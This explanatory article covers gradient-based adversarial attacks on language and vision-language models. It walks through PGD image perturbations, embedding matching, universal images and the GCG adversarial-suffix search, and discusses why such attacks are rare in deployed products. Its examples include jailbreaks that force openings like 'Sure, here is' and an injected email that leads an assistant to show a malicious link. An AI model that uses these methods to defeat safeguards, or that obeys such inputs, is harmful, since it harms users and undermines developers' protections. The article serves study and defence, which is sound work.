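# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on language and vision-language models: how they work and why they are rare in practice

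## What a gradient-based attack is, and what the claim of rarity says

A gradient-based attack on a machine-learning model computes an input that makes the model give an output the attacker has chosen. The attacker uses the model's derivatives, which show how each small change in the input would change the output, to adjust the input repeatedly until the model gives the chosen output. Researchers first built such attacks against programs that sort images into categories. They later extended them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The attacks often succeed in the laboratory when researchers have the model's weights (its internal numerical values), but reports from products in everyday use hardly ever describe one.

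### From tokens to probabilities

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, which is a list as long as the vocabulary with a one in the token's position and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a large table of learned numbers selects one row of the table. This row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. The embeddings of the whole prompt then pass through many layers of arithmetic that use numbers learned in training, called weights. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

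Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe the model accordingly as a function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next one. The probability of a longer reply follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and a reply of k tokens y₁ to yₖ,

p(y₁ … yₖ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

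A VLM accepts images as well as text. A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. In the common design, a separate network called the image encoder condenses the grid into a series of vectors, and a further layer brings them to the same length as the token embeddings. These vectors join the embeddings of the user's text in one sequence, and the same layers process both to produce next-token probabilities. An attacker can change a pixel's color very slightly but can change a token only by replacing it with another. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) therefore note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, that gradient methods apply directly to images, while text is a harder problem because it is discrete.

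### Training changes the weights, an attack changes the input

Suppose a publisher has trained a chatbot about its detective novels to refuse to give away endings, and a reader wants its reply to begin "The culprit is". When the reader asks plainly, the model gives the first of these three tokens a probability of 0.02, the second 0.5 if the first is in place, and the third 0.9 if the first two are. The product is 0.009. The loss measures how far the model is from giving the wanted output. It is the negative natural logarithm of that product, here about 4.7. If the reader rewords the question so that the first probability rises to 0.4 and the others stay the same, the product becomes 0.18 and the loss falls to about 1.7.

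Zou and colleagues use this loss against language models. Token forcing means optimising an input so that the model becomes likely to begin its answer with a chosen sequence of tokens. The attacker does not specify the rest of the answer, and relies on the model's tendency to keep complying once it has started. A low loss therefore makes success likely but does not guarantee it.

The gradient is the list of derivatives that tells the attacker how a small change in each input number would change the loss. If the entry for one pixel's red value is +0.3, raising that value by a tiny amount raises the loss by about 0.3 times that amount, so the attacker lowers the value to reduce the loss. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 such numbers, and one backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all of them. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial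 Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that random noise fools an image classifier only a small fraction of the time, whereas changes in a calculated direction fool it often.

Developers use loss and gradient to build the model in the first place. AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, an introduction for beginners, offers the picture of a height map, with low ground where the model is right and high ground where it is wrong; training walks downhill. Mądry and colleagues set the two problems side by side. With θ for the weights, x for an input, y for the correct output and δ for a change to the input, they are:

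training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

attack: choose δ, within permitted limits, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Unlike training, which adjusts the weights on fixed examples, an attack adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. The attacker in the lecture notes accepts any wrong answer, and so raises the loss on the right answer. An attacker who wants one particular output y*, as in the detective example, lowers the loss on that output by choosing δ to minimise loss(θ, x + δ, y*).

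Attacks on images usually have a perturbation budget, written ε, which limits how much any pixel may change. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for images, takes repeated small gradient steps and brings the image back within the permitted range after each one. Text has no equivalent of a barely visible change, so the attacker typically leaves the request as it is and optimises an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added to the end. The standard search method for this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Neither attack changes the model itself, so any evidence is in the input, the output and any logs that the operator keeps.

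### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers knew before the rise of deep learning that an adversary could mislead a learned classifier. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently used gradient optimisation to do this. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network misclassify images by changing them almost imperceptibly, and found that the same changes could fool a second network trained on different data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the online copy of a 2013 paper, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. The inputs soon became known as adversarial examples, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that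 simple linear classifiers are also vulnerable to them. Over the following decade, algorithms such as PGD, which need little computation, broke defences for image classifiers far more reliably than any human could. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by researchers from several AI companies and universities, the field then approached language models as if they posed the same problem, but gradient attacks were less successful there. They were slow, computationally demanding and unreliable on text, and expert humans routinely beat them by trial and error.

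### Access, attackers and victims

Whether an attacker can compute a gradient depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights. According to Nasr and colleagues, an attacker with this access knows the architecture, can observe the model's internal states, and can differentiate any of its values with respect to the input. Anyone with suitable hardware can get white-box access to an open-weight model, because its weights are available for anyone to download. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. Some black-box services return token probabilities with the text, while others return only the text. Probabilities let an attacker see whether a change to the prompt has made the wanted answer slightly more likely.

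An attacker who lacks the target model's weights has two options. The first is to estimate the gradient from the scores that the target returns for many slightly different inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Estimating the gradient is a borderline case of a gradient-based attack, because the attacker follows an approximate gradient without differentiating the target. The second option is to optimise the input on a surrogate model, which the attacker can access, and then try it on the target. If the input also works on the target, the attack has transferred.

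The attacks also differ in whom they set against whom. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to give what its developer trained it to refuse. The developer's rules are the immediate target, and the people harmed, if any, are those against whom the user then turns the output. In a prompt injection the attacker is a third party who places text or an image in material that the model will read, to make it follow someone other than its user. Here the user is often the victim. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a report by the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, the assistant obeys them and shows a malicious link, and the user clicks on it. (Some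 authors, Vassilev and colleagues among them, also speak of "direct" prompt injection when the user is the attacker. The narrower sense is the more useful one here, because it keeps the two victims apart.)

Attackers can use gradients for both jailbreaks and injections, but under different conditions. A jailbreaker sees every reply and can try again immediately. The scammer in the email example may not see the assistant's output, and does not control the instructions and other messages around the planted text. The optimised string has to work in that unknown context, so an injection that works on a test copy may well fail in the victim's inbox.

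### What "rare" means

The claim of rarity is about attacks observed against deployed systems, and it does not imply that gradient-based attacks are impossible or weak. Its slogan is the title of a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which argues from real-world evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. Later papers word the claim more carefully. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) interprets it to mean that nobody has identified an attacker who computes gradients, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, for network intrusion detectors, that there is no concrete evidence of such an attacker. The careful wording is the defensible one, because records of known attacks can only suggest how attackers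 behave in general. The original claim also dates from the year before GCG and concerned machine learning in general, so it needs separate evidence for language models and VLMs.

The claim of rarity also needs a rule for which cases count, because many supposedly real-world attacks are the work of researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) sorts published cases and separates those in which academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice, since it is often unclear who else would want to do so. Such a demonstration proves that a product was vulnerable, but not that anyone with something to gain has used the method. The rule must also cover copied attacks. When someone pastes a published adversarial suffix into a chatbot, a count of attacks should include it because the suffix was produced using gradients, but a count of attackers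 who compute gradients would not include that person.

The absence of observed attacks has three possible explanations. People may not have tried. They may have tried and failed, leaving only a log entry with an odd string followed by a refusal, which a company has little reason to publish. Or they may have succeeded without anyone noticing. Undetected success deserves more weight for images than for text. An image altered within a small perturbation budget looks ordinary to a human reviewer, and Vassilev and colleagues list detecting an ongoing attack among the field's unsolved problems, because recognising adversarial examples is in general as hard as classifying them correctly. Text optimised without constraints tends to look like gibberish and so has high perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model. This makes it easier to spot if someone looks. Outsiders cannot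 distinguish an attack that a company detected but did not disclose from one that nobody detected.

Laboratory results do not show which meaning is right. Experimenters report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful, and they know how many attempts they made. Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts are made on deployed systems, so a handful of known cases, or none, could mean that very few attacks were tried or that a great many failed.

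### Candidate causes

Lack of access is the most obvious explanation for the rarity of gradient-based attacks. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial AI systems do not provide full access to the model. But lack of access cannot be the whole explanation. Some products run on open-weight models, and an attacker can target the others by tuning inputs on a surrogate model. If those inputs reliably worked on closed models, hiding the weights would achieve little. Vassilev and colleagues regard open-weight models as a feasible route into closed ones, citing the 2023 results of Zou and colleagues. How well such inputs transfer to newer models has to be tested.

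Cost is harder to assess because it has to be weighed against what the attacker gains. Hours of searching on expensive processors are not worth it for one forbidden answer, but they might be for a string that works on thousands of victims, since the attacker pays for the search only once.

Filters would stop attacks after they are attempted. Many products check or alter an input before the model receives it, for instance by rejecting high-perplexity text or paraphrasing it, which can make a finely tuned string or image fail. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the optimisation, but this makes the search harder. If filters were the main reason attacks are rare, company logs should contain many failed attempts, rather than the few expected if the main reason were cost or lack of access.

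The last possible cause is that easier methods are available. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better, partly because the other components of a product have weaknesses too. This could keep gradient-based attacks rare even if attackers had unrestricted access to models and the attacks transferred perfectly. The explanation is especially strong for open-weight models, because someone who has the weights and wants forbidden answers can retrain the model until it stops refusing, which makes a gradient-based jailbreak largely unnecessary. Retraining doesn't help an attacker who wants to plant an injection in someone else's product, because that attacker can't replace the model and can only choose what it reads.

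## How gradients shape an adversarial image

An attacker who wants a model to respond to a picture x with the output y* looks for a change δ that solves

minimise loss(θ, x + δ, y*)

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The index i runs over all the colour values in the picture. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides it by 255 before passing it to the model. The first condition is the perturbation budget. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most eight levels out of 256. Papers often write this as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞, the max norm, is the size of the largest change to any value. The second condition keeps the result a valid picture.

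The budget ε is a rough proxy for how much change a person would notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the max norm as a natural choice but leave better measures of visual similarity to future work. How small ε has to be depends on who will see the picture. Jailbreakers who upload their own pictures don't need to hide the changes, so they can work without a budget. An attacker who wants a victim to give the picture to an assistant needs ε to be small enough that the picture looks ordinary.

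*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) studied images that take control of a VLM's output. It tested both cases and a third, in which the attacker controls only part of the model's input, such as one picture on a web page that an assistant reads from a screenshot. In this third case, the attacker can change any pixels inside a square patch but none outside it. A patch covering 7% of the image was enough when its position was fixed, but a patch that could appear anywhere had to cover about half.

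*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack algorithms, distinguishes attacks that seek the best result within a fixed limit on the size of the change from attacks that seek the smallest change that works. Most of the attacks on VLMs described below use a fixed limit.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so the attacker approaches it in small moves. PGD starts from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats five operations:

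1. Gradient: a forward pass computes the loss for the current image, and a backward pass computes the derivative of the loss for every colour value.
2. Sign: the attacker keeps only the sign of each derivative, plus or minus, and discards its size.
3. Step: each value moves by a small fixed amount α, down if the sign is plus and up if it is minus.
4. Projection: any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value.
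5. Clipping: any value below 0 becomes 0, and any value above 1 becomes 1.

If z is the current image and Π stands for the projection, one round is

z ← clip( Π( z − α × sign(∇ loss(θ, z, y*)) ) ).

Mądry and colleagues have a plus sign in place of the minus, because their attacker accepts any wrong answer.

Suppose the budget is 8 and the step is 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. A red value starts at 120, and its derivative is negative for three rounds. The value rises to 123, then 126, then 129, and projection brings it back to 128. If the derivative turns positive in the fourth round, the value drops to 125. Another value starts at 252. The budget would let it rise to 260, but clipping limits it to 255.

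The attack can ignore the size of each derivative because the max norm budget limits each value separately. Moving one value as far as possible doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so even a value with a tiny derivative might as well move the full distance. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the sign vector is the largest move the max norm allows, and mentions a variant that uses the gradient itself.

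*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which is a single step with α = ε. PGD usually does better because a gradient is reliable only near the point where it is computed, and PGD recomputes it after every step.

A deep network's loss has many local optima, so PGD could get stuck in a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. In each run the loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together even though the resulting images were far apart. The starting point therefore had little effect on the final loss, and each picture had a great many adversarial versions. The researchers conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone would find much better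 adversarial images, though they cannot rule out rare exceptions.

A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the software may have caused the failure. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors.

Some attackers avoid the correction steps by changing variables. *VisInject* (2026), an evaluation of attack images for VLMs, describes a method that writes each colour value as 0.5 + γ tanh(u) and optimises u. Since tanh(u) lies between −1 and 1, every u gives a valid colour value if γ is at most 0.5.

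### Why tiny changes are enough

A change of eight levels out of 256 is hard to see, and it is not obvious why it should reverse a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offers an explanation based on the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. After the attack the score is

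w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

To make the last term as large as possible, the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. Each change adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so the total shift is ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. With ε = 8/255, the largest shift is

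(8/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

Each number contributes only about 0.00003, but all the contributions point the same way. Random noise of the same size behaves very differently. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of n:

(8/255) × √150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 0.012.

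The calculated change typically moves the score nearly 400 times as far as the noise does, even though it changes no pixel by more than the noise does. Suppose the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it does to the probability that it doesn't. A shift of 4.7 raises the probability of "cat" from 5% to about 86%. When the noise happened to raise the score, it would typically raise the probability from 5% to only about 5.06%.

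The possible shift grows with the number of pixels, because the budget limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change. If the weights stayed the same size, an image with a quarter as many pixels would allow a shift of only about 1.2.

For a linear classifier, one step in the direction of the gradient's signs is the worst change within the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this step on a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was large, at ε = 0.25, but the digits were nearly black and white, so people could still read them easily. The same paper found that training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helps. A small neural network misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits after this training, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training.

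Deep networks are not linear, so the explanation applies to them only in part. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along straight lines through the space of images and found markedly more non-linearity in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that a network is close to linear where the attack takes place. The example still shows that many small aligned changes can add up, but it can't be used to predict how far a real network's output will move.

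### Forcing tokens and matching embeddings

A classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, so the choice of loss is fairly obvious. Researchers have used two main objectives to attack VLMs.

The first is token forcing through the whole model. For a user's question q and a wanted reply of k tokens t₁ to tₖ, the attacker solves

minimise −[ log p(t₁ | x + δ, q) + … + log p(tₖ | x + δ, q, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) ], subject to the budget.

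The loss is the same as in the detective example, but the attacker now adjusts pixels instead of rewording the question. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built versions of several open VLMs in which every operation from the pixels to the next-token scores is differentiable, and ran PGD on them for up to 500 steps. They scored each target token as if the model had already produced the earlier ones, so the attacker does not have to generate the reply token by token. The backward pass runs from the next-token scores through the language model, the layer that connects it to the image encoder, and the encoder itself to reach the pixels, so the attacker needs the weights of all three.

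Because the language model is part of the calculation, the attacker can aim for almost any short text. *Robust CLIP* (2024) gives examples from LLaVA, an open-weight VLM, at ε = 4/255. Instead of describing the picture, the model produced investment advice, an insult or the beginning of a command to send an email. With an image encoder hardened by further training on perturbed images, it described roughly what the pictures showed.

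The budget an attacker needs depends on the target. Bailey and colleagues forced LLaVA to reply with one fixed sentence in 94% of tests at ε = 4/255 and in none at 2/255. That result covers one model, one sentence and one optimisation procedure, so it does not establish a safe limit. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes an attack that uses full access to a VLM's weights to change how the model interprets an image, within budgets of 4/255 or less. The paper warns against treating budgets below 4/255 as safe when testing robustness, but it does not test whether the attack still works after the image is re-encoded.

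Token forcing can also target a pattern of behaviour instead of a fixed reply. Bailey and colleagues wanted an image that would make LLaVA behave as if its prompt said that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. They recorded the token probabilities that the model produced with that statement in the prompt, then optimised an image to reproduce those probabilities without the statement. The text of the model's replies would have been a poor guide on its own, because for most questions, such as what the capital of the United States is, the statement changes the probabilities but not the answer.

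With no limit on the perturbation, the image led to answers consistent with the move on 85% of 20 test questions. The model named the Tiber as the river beside the tower, for example. With a budget of ε = 8/255, the figure fell to 5%, although the same budget forced the fixed sentence 99% of the time. In this experiment, getting the model to apply a false belief across many answers took a much larger budget than getting it to output a single sentence.

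The second objective is to match the embedding of another picture. If f is an image encoder and x′ is a picture of what the attacker wants the model to report, the attacker solves

maximise f(x + δ) · f(x′), subject to the budget.

The dot product is large when the two embeddings point in the same direction. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) start with the description they want, have an image generator draw it, and use the drawing as x′. In one of their examples, a VLM called BLIP-2 captions a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car. They also tried replacing f(x′) with an embedding of the description itself, using a text encoder trained to match the image encoder. They suspected that matching an image to text would be less reliable, because research had suggested that such models largely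 ignore word order.

An attacker needs much less access for embedding matching, which uses the image encoder but not the language model. Many VLMs use a published encoder, and some leave it unchanged. Carlini and colleagues note that LLaVA's developers froze the weights of its encoder, CLIP, while they trained the rest. Anyone who downloads that version of CLIP can compute exact gradients for LLaVA's encoder without the rest of LLaVA. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes this kind of access and gives the example of a VLM that mistakes a military tank for an ambulance.

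Leaving out the language model also limits what the attacker can achieve. If the match is good, the language model receives roughly the same vectors as it would from the picture x′ and responds as it would to that picture. It gives a false description when asked what the image shows, and it may answer follow-up questions consistently with that description, as it did in some of Zhao and colleagues' conversations. But imitating an ordinary picture will not make a VLM answer every question with a particular web link, because the ordinary picture itself would not do that.

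An attacker might instead try to match the image's embedding to that of a written instruction. Bailey and colleagues report that an earlier team tried this but could not bring the embeddings close enough to have much effect, because image and text embeddings lie too far apart. They found the same in their own informal tests. They describe embedding matching as changing the data in an image, whereas their own method hides instructions there. Getting a model to misdescribe an image is still enough for some purposes, such as getting a banned picture past an automated moderator.

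### One image for many questions and several models

An image optimised for one question may stop working when the user asks another, which is a particular problem for prompt injection. The solution is to add up the loss over many questions. An attacker who wants the image to work on several models adds up the loss over those as well:

minimise the sum, over all prompts q and all models m, of lossₘ(x + δ, q, y*), subject to the budget.

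A sum over many prompts produces a universal image, and a sum over several models treats them as an ensemble. An attacker can use either or both. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) optimises a single image over varied prompts and several models.

To make their images universal, Bailey and colleagues optimised them over 52,000 ordinary instructions. Each step can use a small random batch of instructions, which gives a good enough estimate of the gradient. When they tested the images on 1,000 new instructions, the model replied to all of them with the fixed sentence at ε = 32/255. More recent work, such as *Attention Hijacking* (2026), also seeks an image that draws the same reply whatever question accompanies it, so that the attacker doesn't have to optimise it again.

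Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, achieved broader universality with much less material. They used no questions and optimised an image to make 66 offensive sentences more probable. The image then led the model to comply with harmful requests on subjects those sentences did not cover. They compare this to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a task by optimising its input and leaving its weights unchanged. On this view, the image puts the model into a generally compliant state, and the 66 sentences are examples of that state.

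Adding models to the sum can be surprisingly easy. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images against eight VLMs at once. They reached the same loss in about as many steps as for one VLM, although each step required gradients from all eight. One plausible reason is that an image has so many adjustable numbers that a single change can lower the loss on several models. Bailey and colleagues found more of a trade-off when they optimised one image on two models, with success rates of 99.8% on one and 80.6% on the other.

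Embedding matching also works with an ensemble of encoders. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) sum the mismatch over three versions of CLIP and adjust each encoder's weight during optimisation. They take 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They hope that features common to all three encoders will also matter to models whose weights they can't access.

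An adversarial image is usually called "universal" because it works across many prompts, but it may still fail on other models. The images that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised on eight VLMs worked on all eight but had little or no effect on most others.

### Why an image is an easier target than text

Colour values are not truly continuous, because an image file stores each one as one of 256 levels. The attacker can ignore this while optimising and round each value to the nearest level at the end, as Bailey and colleagues did. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, which is a sixteenth of a budget of 8/255. The rounding errors also have no particular relation to the gradient, so their effects should largely cancel, like the noise in the linear example.

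With text, an attacker can't rely on the gradient alone, because the embedding of a replacement token may lie far from that of the old one, where the derivative is no longer reliable. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising replacements, but then has to test them.

An image also gives an attacker far more options than text does. In MiniGPT-4, a VLM, an image takes up as much of the input as 32 tokens of text. Qi and colleagues counted about 10^362,507 possible images, against at most 10^128 strings of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. A budget of 8/255 limits each value to at most 17 levels, which still leaves up to about 10^185,000 images. The extra options help an attacker with a gradient, who can push all 150,528 values in a useful direction at the same time, but not one guessing at random. When Qi and colleagues optimised text for the same loss over the same number of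 iterations, it took about 12 times as much computation as optimising an image.

Text attacks are difficult at least partly because an attack can fail to find a suitable string even when one exists. Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce an unlikely token. They then tested two text attacks of the time on the same tasks, and the better one solved only 11%. GCG came out shortly afterwards and was a considerable improvement.

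Images kept a clear advantage over text in some tasks, even when the text attack used GCG. Bailey and colleagues compared the two on LLaVA, letting GCG choose 32 tokens freely. GCG forced the exact fixed sentence in 13.5% of tests, compared with 99% for an image with a budget of 8/255. Most of GCG's failures did contain the sentence but added other words after it, and the test counted only exact matches. The gap was much smaller for jailbreaks, which need no exact wording, with GCG succeeding in 82% of tests and images in 92%. In this experiment, using text instead of an image was therefore a much greater disadvantage for an attacker who needed an exact link or command than for a jailbreaker.

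## How gradients guide the search for an adversarial string

Text attacks use the same kind of loss as image attacks, but PGD's small steps don't work on tokens. Suppose a suffix contains the token "cat", and the gradient shows that the loss would fall if the token's embedding moved slightly in some direction. The attacker can calculate the new vector but can't type it, because no token has that embedding. Similarly, the point halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "piano" doesn't correspond to any word.

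Someone who runs the model on their own computer can feed it such vectors directly. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* that this method produces no tokens, so an attacker can't use it against a service that accepts only text or try the result on another model. An attacker who needs text has to search among whole tokens. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes. There are 640,000 ways to change just one token in a suffix, and the only exact test of each is to run the model on it.

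### The loss and its gradient

For a request q, a suffix s and a wanted opening of k tokens t₁ to tₖ, the attacker solves

minimise −[ log p(t₁ | q, s) + … + log p(tₖ | q, s, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) ], where every token of s comes from the vocabulary.

This is the token-forcing loss again, with the suffix as the part that the attacker may change. Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete answer as the target because many different answers would satisfy the attacker, and some may be far more probable under the model than the one chosen. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works for many. A target of just "Sure" is too general, because a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely. They therefore used an opening that repeats the request in affirmative form. For the detective novels, the target might be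 "Sure, here is the name of the culprit".

The attacker needs to know how replacing a token would change this loss. Software normally looks up the token's row in the embedding table, and a lookup has no derivative. The attacker can instead use the equivalent multiplication by the one-hot vector, which does have one, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, a study that uses such searches to find what a model's internal features respond to. The attacker computes the gradient as if the ones and zeros could vary continuously. One backward pass then gives, for each position in the suffix, a derivative for every token in the vocabulary.

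Each entry is a dot product. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding e, and eᵥ is the embedding of some other token v, then the entry for v is

gᵥ = G · eᵥ.

Replacing the current token with v moves the embedding from e to eᵥ. If the loss were linear in between, the new loss would be

loss(eᵥ) ≈ loss(e) + G · (eᵥ − e).

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that loss(e) and G · e are the same for every candidate at a given position, so ranking the candidates by gᵥ also ranks them by estimated loss. A single backward pass therefore estimates the loss for all 640,000 replacements, but the estimate is poor for tokens far from the current one in embedding space.

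### From HotFlip and AutoPrompt to GCG

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this estimate to fool a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them by topic. They represented a letter swap as a vector with −1 in the old letter's place and +1 in the new one's, so the estimated change in the loss is the new letter's derivative minus the old letter's. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. For attacks that needed several changes, they used a beam search, which keeps a set of partly altered texts and extends the most promising.

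HotFlip uses gradients to estimate how each possible change would affect the loss, then picks the change with the best estimate. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a method for finding tokens that models handle abnormally, describes this as a weakness because the estimate can be wrong and HotFlip evaluates only one candidate per round.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, looked for trigger words that would help a language model fill in a blank correctly. They wanted to find out what models had learned in training, not to attack them. For one trigger position at a time, they used the gradient to shortlist the most promising tokens, then added a check by running the model with each token in place and keeping the best. Their best template for getting the model RoBERTa to judge film reviews put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. The phrase means nothing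 to a reader, but RoBERTa classified 91% of reviews correctly with it, compared with 85% with a prompt the researchers had written by hand.

Zou and colleagues created GCG by making what they call a seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt. In each round, AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads the same number of tests across the whole suffix. On Vicuna, a small open-weight chatbot, this more than tripled the share of target strings that the attack could make the model output exactly. A plausible reason is that AutoPrompt wastes a round whenever it picks a position where no replacement helps.

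### One round of GCG

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats five operations:

1. Gradient: a forward and a backward pass compute gᵥ for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix.
2. Shortlist: at each position, the attacker keeps the k tokens with the most negative derivatives.
3. Swaps: the attacker picks a position at random and a token at random from its shortlist, and makes that one replacement in a copy of the suffix. Doing this B times gives B candidates, each one token away from the current suffix.
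4. Test: a forward pass on each candidate computes its true loss.
5. Selection: the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

"Coordinate" in the method's name refers to changing one position at a time, and "greedy" to taking the best candidate of the round without planning ahead. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, k was 256 and B was 512. The shortlists cut the 640,000 possible replacements in the example above to 5,120, and the attacker tested about a tenth of those. The forward passes for these tests account for most of the computation. In the published algorithm, the best candidate replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher.

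Zou and colleagues make suffixes universal by the method used for images, adding up the losses over many requests and sometimes several models. Before adding the requests' gradients, they limit the length of each one so that no single request dominates the sum. They got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones. If the models split text into the same tokens, their lists of derivatives have corresponding entries, so the attacker can add the lists.

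GCG is still the standard baseline, and researchers outside security also use it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, reproduces the algorithm as Zou and colleagues published it.

### A toy example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, x and y, that the suffix has a single position, and that the loss is (x − 1)² + y². The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). The vocabulary has four other tokens:

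| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | −6 | 4 |
| B | (1, 0.2) | −2 | 0.04 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| D | (−1, 0) | +2 | 4 |

A has by far the lowest estimated loss, −5, which is impossible because this loss can't be negative. The loss does fall as x increases from 0, as the gradient indicates, but it is lowest at x = 1, and A lies far beyond that point. An attacker who relied on the estimate alone would choose A and raise the loss from 1 to 4. To avoid this mistake, the attacker can run the model on the two candidates with the lowest estimates and choose the one with the lower actual loss. That is B, which brings the loss almost to zero.

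In GCG, the attacker also uses the gradient to decide which tokens to test, then runs forward passes to choose between them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, note that if the gradient reflected the true effect of each replacement, a shortlist of one would be enough. On this view, GCG tests hundreds of candidates in every round because the gradient estimates those effects poorly.

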